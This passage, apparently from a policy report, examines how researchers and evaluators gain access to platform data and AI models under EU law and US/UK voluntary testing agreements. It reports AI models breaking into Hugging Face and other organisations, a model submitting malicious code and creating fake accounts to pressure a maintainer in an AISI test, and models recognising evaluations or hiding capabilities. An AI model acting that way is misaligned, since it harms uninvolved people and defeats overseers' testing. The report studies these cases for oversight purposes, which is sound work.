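X then had to propose remedies. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company promised eligible researchers free data, faster screening and terms that do not prohibit scraping. The Board for Digital Services, in which the national coordinators sit, thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of its weak audit measures. The Commission still accepted it in July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to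 carry it out. Researchers may therefore wait until January 2027 for the changes, more than three years after the investigation opened.

Like X, Meta and TikTok came under suspicion of making public data too hard for researchers to obtain. The European Commission reached that preliminary view of the two companies in October 2025. As of November 2026, its list showed no fine on either.

### Researchers in court

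Researchers have also gone to court themselves to enforce access to public data, which has been quicker. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that studies elections, first sued X together with the civil liberties group GFF over Germany's federal election of February 2025, seeking figures on the reach, likes and shares of posts. GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference* reports that the Berlin Regional Court initially ordered X to hand over the data, but the oral hearing was set for 13 May, long after the vote.

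The next case concerned Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. X rejected the organisation's application on 12 December 2025, a week after the Commission had fined it for obstructing researchers. The organisation sought an injunction on 17 December, but six days later the regional court refused it, ruling that German courts had no jurisdiction because X has its EU base in Ireland (Berlin Court of Appeal, 2026).

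The appeal court disagreed and on 17 February ordered X to open its API to the organisation, without quotas, until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, nearly eight weeks before the vote (Cyprus Mail, *German court orders X to share data on Hungary’s election content*, 2026).

The court issued its order two months after the filing, which is fast for a court and much faster than the Commission's case. The ruling gave temporary access to one organisation, but its reasoning on jurisdiction could help many others, since researchers in Germany need not go to Ireland to sue. The case also shows the value of a duty that the company owes directly to the researcher. On the vetted route, the company has no comparable duty that can be enforced until a coordinator has issued a request.

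### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought the chatbot under these rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Brandstätter and Tar (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*, describe ChatGPT as the first standalone AI service the Commission directly supervises under the DSA. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Ireland's coordinator will again decide on vetted requests.

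The label is odd because the DSA has no category for AI services. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission can regulate Grok through X, and opened an investigation into it in January 2026. Neither Claude nor the Gemini app is on the November list.

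Nobody has tested what a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for, but the examples in the delegated act apply fairly well to ChatGPT. A team studying elections might request a sample of conversations about voting, the web pages ChatGPT cited in them, and the records of answers that a filter blocked. A team studying mental health might ask for the results of OpenAI's A/B tests comparing more and less flattering versions of the chatbot.

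The university team from the first section could ask for the records of real use that it lacked. Those records are data in the ordinary sense, as are the accompanying reasoning traces if OpenAI stores them. The team would have to connect its question to a systemic risk, and its best argument would probably be that it is checking a safeguard. If OpenAI relies on safety tests to limit harm to users, the effectiveness of that safeguard depends partly on how well the tests predict ChatGPT's real behaviour.

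OpenAI would probably object that its reasoning traces are confidential. It would then have to propose an alternative, and the coordinator could grant access through a secure environment instead of refusing it. Privacy is a more difficult objection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and jobs, and removing names from a long conversation doesn't reliably hide who wrote it. A coordinator might reasonably allow the team to run an analysis on such records without reading them.

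The public-data route seems less promising because most conversations are private. Researchers could argue that ChatGPT's answers are themselves publicly accessible, like a page of search results, since anyone can get one by typing a question. If regulators accepted this, OpenAI could not use its terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting answers in bulk, which would come close to legally guaranteeing the query volume the university team needs. OpenAI could reply that an answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, and that Article 40 requires a company to share data but not to generate it.

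### Records of a service and access to a model

Even a generous reading of Article 40 would not give the team access to the model itself. Records show how ChatGPT responded to the prompts people happened to send, but to find out why it responded that way, researchers have to choose the prompts themselves.

If the records showed that ChatGPT behaved better in conversations that looked like tests, the difference might have nothing to do with the model recognising a test, because people who write test-like prompts may also ask simpler questions or ask about different subjects. The team can separate these explanations only by giving the model the same task with and without the test-like cue. Records are even less able to replace an experiment like the one on o3's edited reasoning, because they don't contain the answers the model would have given after an edit.

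A company has little reason to store all the activations from hundreds of millions of conversations, so OpenAI could answer a request for them on the first of the two grounds, that it does not have the data. To produce the activations, it would have to run the model again with measuring tools attached, and Article 40 does not clearly oblige it to do that.

Researchers have only a weak argument that model weights qualify for access under the DSA. The law does not define "data", which leaves room for the claim, but the delegated act's examples are mostly records of users, content and decisions, and a company would have a very strong security objection to a request to copy its most valuable model. Under Article 40(3), only regulators, meaning the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator, can require companies to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. The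 EU's AI Act has separate rules on access to the models themselves.

Timing also limits the duty. Researchers can request the results of tests run before a feature launches, but 33 weeks later the company may have launched the feature and replaced it. Article 40 is therefore better suited to establishing how a service has affected its users than to warning them in advance.

### Who and what the duty leaves out

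The vetted route excludes most journalists because they do not work for research organisations. The public-data route is more open, but a reporter at a commercial newspaper may struggle to show independence from commercial interests. There is a fair argument for excluding journalists from the vetted route when the data are private records, such as people's viewing histories, because a university can answer for how a researcher handles them and anyone can report on the results, which must be free to read. The argument is much less persuasive for aggregate figures that identify nobody, such as the outcome of an A/B test.

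*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that access is open in principle to researchers anywhere who meet the conditions. Their research must, however, concern risks in the EU. A Brazilian team could use Article 40 to study a German election with TikTok's internal data, but not a Brazilian one. This restriction would matter less for much AI safety research, because a finding about how ChatGPT treats users in Germany may well hold elsewhere.

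The restriction to systemic risks is more limiting. A biologist studying how ideas spread has no claim to the data, however good the project, and a safety researcher has to present a question about a model as a question about society. The usual justification is that a company should not have to open its records to anyone who is curious, and that a defined purpose gives regulators something to check. The decision against X suggests that the Commission will interpret "systemic risks" broadly, so the restriction may exclude less research than it appears to.

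Lack of funding also keeps researchers out. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. One is that funders want to know that a project will have its data, but researchers need funding to pursue the data. The paper notes that this problem falls hardest on early-career researchers and those with few resources. A well-staffed university can manage a year of correspondence with a regulator more easily than a doctoral student can.

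Companies have argued against the scheme mainly on privacy grounds. In Weller's account, they insisted that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly, although they regularly sell such data. Those sales weaken their credibility on privacy, but the risk is real, and the rules let coordinators consult data protection authorities and require secure environments with individual logins. The European Commission's delegated act also states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation under which a company may process personal data to provide access, which settles a point that Facebook had left unclear in 2021. A company that receives a reasoned request therefore cannot refuse it simply by saying that privacy law prohibits access.

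The rules may change after the Commission's evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. It began collecting evidence on 4 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* mentions the range of services that the law covers, so the question of how it applies to chatbots could come up. The document does not single out researchers' access to data for review, but academics can raise it in their responses until 22 January 2027.

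## Outside evaluators under the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers the models that the Digital Services Act largely leaves out, but it gives the power to examine them to the European Commission, not to researchers. Outsiders who want to run their own tests depend on a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give some outside evaluators access to their models and not to retaliate against them.

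### What the Act requires of developers

The Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could seriously harm public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that is under review.

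*Article 55* of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The article does not require outside testing, but the code of practice, which turns these general duties into specific steps, does expect it. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does not follow the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough.

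### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the documentation was insufficient. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

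A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, lets the Commission demand the weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and query volumes, and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

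The Commission can also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. This access would cover most of what the university team wants to do, including editing a reasoning trace and changing activations to make the model less likely to recognize a test. Anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the model.

However, the team has no right to any of this. In Hohfeld's terms, the developer owes its duty to the Commission. The team could take part only if the Commission appointed its members as independent experts. They would then investigate the Commission's question and would have to keep sensitive information confidential.

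The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement. Before appointing them, it has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models, such as those at Apollo, gained it under such contracts. Under the regulation, these links don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence it is willing to give up to get experienced evaluators.

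#### The scientific panel

Outside experts also have a standing role on the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then use any of its powers over general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025) shows that panel members can see the answers as far as their task requires, with due regard to trade secrets. An alert may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. The university team could therefore send its findings to the panel and hope it issues an alert, but neither the panel nor the Commission would have to act on them.

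### Outside evaluation before release

Independent experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An early draft committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", such as by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text no longer names the AI Office as a tester. In Appendix 3.5, signatories instead agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market. Signatories must reassess the model if its capabilities or uses later change materially.

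An evaluator is "independent external" if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A university team plainly fits this definition. A company that the developer pays for a single test may also fit, since a fee does not necessarily create dependence.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer".** The developer compares it with an earlier model that has already been through the process, or that was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk, and there must be no other known reason to think it more dangerous.
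- **Nobody suitable is available.** The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A flagship model that outperforms its predecessor should not qualify for the first exception, though a smaller and cheaper version might. Evaluation awareness makes the comparison harder, because a model could become better at recognising tests without scoring higher on any benchmark, and could even score lower by hiding what it can do. The exception would then depend on whether the developer knew about the change.

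Evaluators must receive "adequate access", including, where appropriate, to activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safety measures. This could be a "helpful-only" version, if one exists, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous ones. Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data, the system prompt and earlier test results, as well as enough computing power and engineering support. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission.

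The code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

The developer must report on all this to the AI Office, describing the access it gave evaluators and explaining why it chose them, or justifying its decision to use no evaluators. It must also include any available reports by the evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

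### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the code requires signatories to provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" with "adequate free access" to it. The access covers the most capable version on the market, any reasoning traces it has, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. The developer can provide access through an interface, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It does not have to provide access if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.

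Signatories choose the evaluators, but they have to publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". They can set stricter criteria for access to the model version with the fewest safety measures than for access to the public version. This is reasonable because the version with the fewest safety measures might help someone build a weapon.

In the same measure, signatories promise that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

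The copyright petition and the company safe harbors lacked this combination. An exemption cannot supply free access to an unfiltered model, because the developer has to commit to providing it. The ban on legal retaliation works like a liability exemption, at least against the developer's own claims. The ban on technical retaliation stops the developer from closing an evaluator's account over an embarrassing result, a protection close to the immunity described in the first section.

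The promise leaves two gaps in protection. First, it covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the developer has accepted. A researcher who applied, was rejected and then ran the same tests from an ordinary account would probably have to rely on the company's own safe harbor, if it had one. Second, the promise appears in Measure 3.5, which is about models already on the market, and the appendix on testing before release does not repeat it. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw before launch may therefore have less freedom to publish than one who finds it afterwards.

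### What the university team would get

The team's question fits the code unusually well, because loss of human control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the code lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. The team could therefore describe the experiment as it is, rather than present its question as one about society, as the Digital Services Act would require.

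The table compares the team's seven needs with what the code offers to evaluators whom a developer has accepted.

| Need | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Yes | Yes, free |
| High query volume | An "adequate" computing budget | "Adequate" access, with no figure |
| A version without safety filters | The one with the fewest safety measures, where appropriate | The one with the fewest safety measures |
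| Full reasoning traces | Where appropriate | Yes, if the model has them |
| Internal activations | Where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| The right to fine-tune | Mentioned as a testing method, but not as a form of access | Not mentioned |
| Access before release | Yes | No |

Before release, the team might get everything it needs, but it would have to win a place, of which there would probably be very few, and finish in about four weeks. After release, it would have more time and a better chance of being accepted, and it would get the unfiltered model it could not obtain through a safe harbor. It could compare the model's behaviour with and without the extra line about a benchmark and check whether the output mentioned being tested.

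The code's promise of access after release does not mention activations, so the team could not insist on measuring recognition that the model does not put in writing. The code mentions access to reasoning traces but not a right to edit them, so a developer could let the team read o3's reasoning but refuse to let it repeat Apollo's experiment. The code also does not promise records of real use, which the team would have to seek from ChatGPT under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

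### How much the developer decides

Much depends on the words "adequate", "suitable" and "appropriate", and the glossary defines only the last. It defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer can't call a restriction appropriate merely because it is convenient. The code's introduction also says that signatories should interpret their commitments in light of that purpose. If the team could show that its experiment required activations, it would have a good argument that evaluators testing for the same problem before release should have access to them.

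The code is much less specific about the number of evaluators. Three might be adequate for a narrow question about biological weapons but far too few for a question about how a model behaves in thousands of situations. A developer could also publish the required criteria but set them so high that only its existing partners qualified. The appendix suggests a doctorate, published research or three years' work in the field as evidence of expertise, which most university teams could offer. Many would find it harder to have security arrangements in place before release, which the appendix also requires of evaluators.

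The code doesn't specify how quickly a developer must answer an application, how long access after release should last, or whether a rejected applicant gets reasons. The process under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is slow, but it at least gives the decision to a regulator and requires an explanation for a refusal.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, the one that matters to outside evaluators. Meta is not on the list. According to the website GPAI Safeguards, Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", and Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not take part in the process.

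Some of these absences matter less than they seem to, because researchers can study a downloadable model without the developer's help. This does not apply to these companies' closed models.

The code is now also used to judge companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, with the code's provisions on outside evaluation.

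The public programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to safety researchers do not meet Measure 3.5, because neither guarantees access to the model version with the fewest safety measures. The companies may be giving evaluators that version under private agreements and telling the AI Office about it. A researcher could not easily find out, because the companies send their full reports only to the AI Office.

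### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the meantime, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The official texts in the European Commission's *Article 91* and *Article 92* would flag any passage that the package had changed, and neither contains a flag.

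The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the start, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

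Two incidents soon tested the new powers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

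The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The AI Office was therefore asking about outside evaluation within weeks of gaining its powers, though the Commission has not published the questions or the replies.

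*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. The publicly reported steps so far are requests for information rather than evaluations under Article 92. This is the expected order, because the Commission can begin an evaluation to check compliance only when the information it has already gathered is insufficient. In September its spokesman threatened stronger measures, saying that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

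Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to incidents in which a model escapes from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act does not apply to a model until it goes on sale, the Commission could not use Article 92 to examine it while the developer was still deciding whether to launch. The code would then matter more, because its signatories have agreed to assess risks throughout development.

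### Objections from industry

Developers worry first about security. Evaluators with an unfiltered model could leak a dangerous answer or lose their login details to a criminal, and access to activations gives a thief more to steal. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sets out safeguards for remote evaluations to protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. Remote evaluation lets the developer keep the weights on its own machines, but it does not stop evaluators from misusing what they see. The code's requirement of sound security arrangements is therefore fair, provided developers do not use it to exclude every university.

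Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, because computing time for a few outside teams is a small part of what they spend on a new model. Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for support. Four weeks of outside testing may cost much more than the computing time if it delays a launch while competitors release their own models. Developers can reduce the delay by giving evaluators an early version, but the results may not hold for the released model.

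Qualified evaluators are scarce, because they need both expertise in a subject such as biological weapons and experience of testing AI models, and few people have both. The exception for an unsuccessful search allows for this shortage, but developers could also use it to avoid outside evaluation. The provisions on outside evaluation do not specify evaluators' pay, so a call with poor terms might attract nobody. The AI Office can guard against this by examining the justification that the developer must include in its report. Wider access after release would also help, because more people would learn to do the work.

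### Objections from researchers

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses is still bound by Article 55. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which may be difficult if it never lets outsiders test its models. GPAI Safeguards reports a warning from the Commission that companies outside the code "may face increased regulatory oversight". This pressure is indirect, however. A signatory that broke its promise to one research team would not necessarily break the law, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

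The objection that individual researchers have no remedy is harder to answer. A generic drug maker that cannot get samples can sue under the CREATES Act, and Democracy Reporting International won an injunction against X. The code gives no comparable right to an evaluator who is refused access. If a signatory sued an evaluator in California, the evaluator would probably have to persuade the judge that a commitment made under a European code could serve as a defence.

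The refused team could complain through the AI Office's tool, which is open to anyone, but it would have fewer rights than a company that builds products on the model. If such a company's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the company express its views before deciding to close the case without a fine. The implementing regulation does not give researchers that right.

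## Access by voluntary agreement in the United States and Britain

The institutes that test AI models for the British and American governments depend on developers' consent for access, as do private evaluators. None of them can demand a model's weights, as the European Commission can. With developers' consent, they have often studied the newest models before release, which no law guarantees to a university team. But in September 2026 the White House asked two companies to keep new models from the British testers, who had no legal right to see them.

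### Who tests, and on what terms

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreeing to give it access to new models before and after public release (Communications of the ACM, *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*). Such memorandums record what each side intends to do and normally can't be enforced in court.

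The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its parent, the Commerce Department, announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and related research. Developers may also give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The university team would need such a model, but even CAISI gets one only if the developer chooses to supply it.

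Private evaluators negotiate access with each developer. The best known are Apollo and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Their access varies. OpenAI worked with Apollo on an experiment that edited o3's reasoning, whereas outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

Developers' control over what evaluators publish also varies. AISI has published its own evaluations, including some that embarrassed developers. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, according to METR, which added that none of its other published reports had needed a company's approval.

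The government can stop CAISI from publishing its results. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations and work with other agencies. Unpublished evaluations may still serve national security, but independent researchers can't check or build on them.

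### What the testers found

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. No earlier model had finished the attack. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

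Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at the first exercise. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for three successes against six, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The second exercise is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

Nobody with an ordinary account could have run these tests, since Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected partners. The public version released in June would not have helped much, because its filters blocked nearly all of Vals AI's cybersecurity questions.

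Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

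AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

The university team wants to run experiments in which researchers change one fact in the prompt and compare the model's behaviour. AISI could run them on a version without cyber safeguards, but the result does not show whether the newer models have become safer or only better at recognising a test.

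### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The order's number is 14409, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It asks developers to let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners (R&D World, 2026). Those partners may get the models well before the public launch.

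A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the cut to 30 days to reported lobbying. Thirty days is still a long time in this industry, where the median gap between a leading developer's major releases was 49 days in 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World.

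The review concerns cyberattacks, so it might not examine whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models to review. The administration finalised the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the process applies only to closed models. This limit is strange, because a review before release would be especially valuable for a very capable open-weight model. Outsiders can examine such a model without help once it is public, but its developer cannot take back the copies if they find something dangerous.

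The order expressly bars using its provisions to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Critics doubt that developers feel free to refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

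OpenAI complied but objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, according to the account republished in the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank, a critic of Trump, infers that OpenAI agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI has not said so, but a company in its position would have had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

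### How Britain lost early access and regained it

The export controls in June had already cut off foreign users. The British government asked for an exemption, and a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it beforehand, though comparable American organisations had. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the lack of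 access to Mythos 5.1 could reasonably have been seen as one company's choice.

On 22 September the two companies launched more models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the second blow to AISI that month. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the day after it appeared.

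The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". OpenAI's sharing of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy only if American agencies had finished with the model first. It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's actions on 1 September. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

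On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The newspaper also reported that AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

The White House had a serious security argument. Mythos found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws for about 50 partners, according to R&D World, and an attacker with the same tool could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them, so it makes sense to warn the people who run power grids and banks first. But AISI had been testing Mythos since April, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, keeping a model from AISI until after launch could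 make the most thorough government test too late to delay the release.

### Access that rests on goodwill

The White House could interrupt the British tests with a request, because no law required the companies to allow them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had noted that the June order gave the American government a preview ahead of every other partner. The timing of AISI's access therefore depended on Washington as well as on the developer.

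*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says developers can now share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration. In Hohfeld's terms, the reversal restored the companies' privilege to share models but gave AISI no claim-right to receive them. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

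The episode divided observers. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on volunteers, and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that American officials might see foreign institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

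His prediction may be too pessimistic, since Britain recovered its access less than three weeks after Politico's report, but it needed a minister to get it back. A university has far less influence in Washington, and a developer that turned down its researchers would have even less reason to explain why.

A legal duty would not have resolved the disagreement. If the US government asked a company to withhold a model that the European Commission had demanded under the AI Act, the company would have to choose between offending the US government and risking an EU fine. But it could not quietly drop the test. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to rely on negotiation and waited months for access to Mythos 5. When it began testing in September, it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

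### The White House Accord

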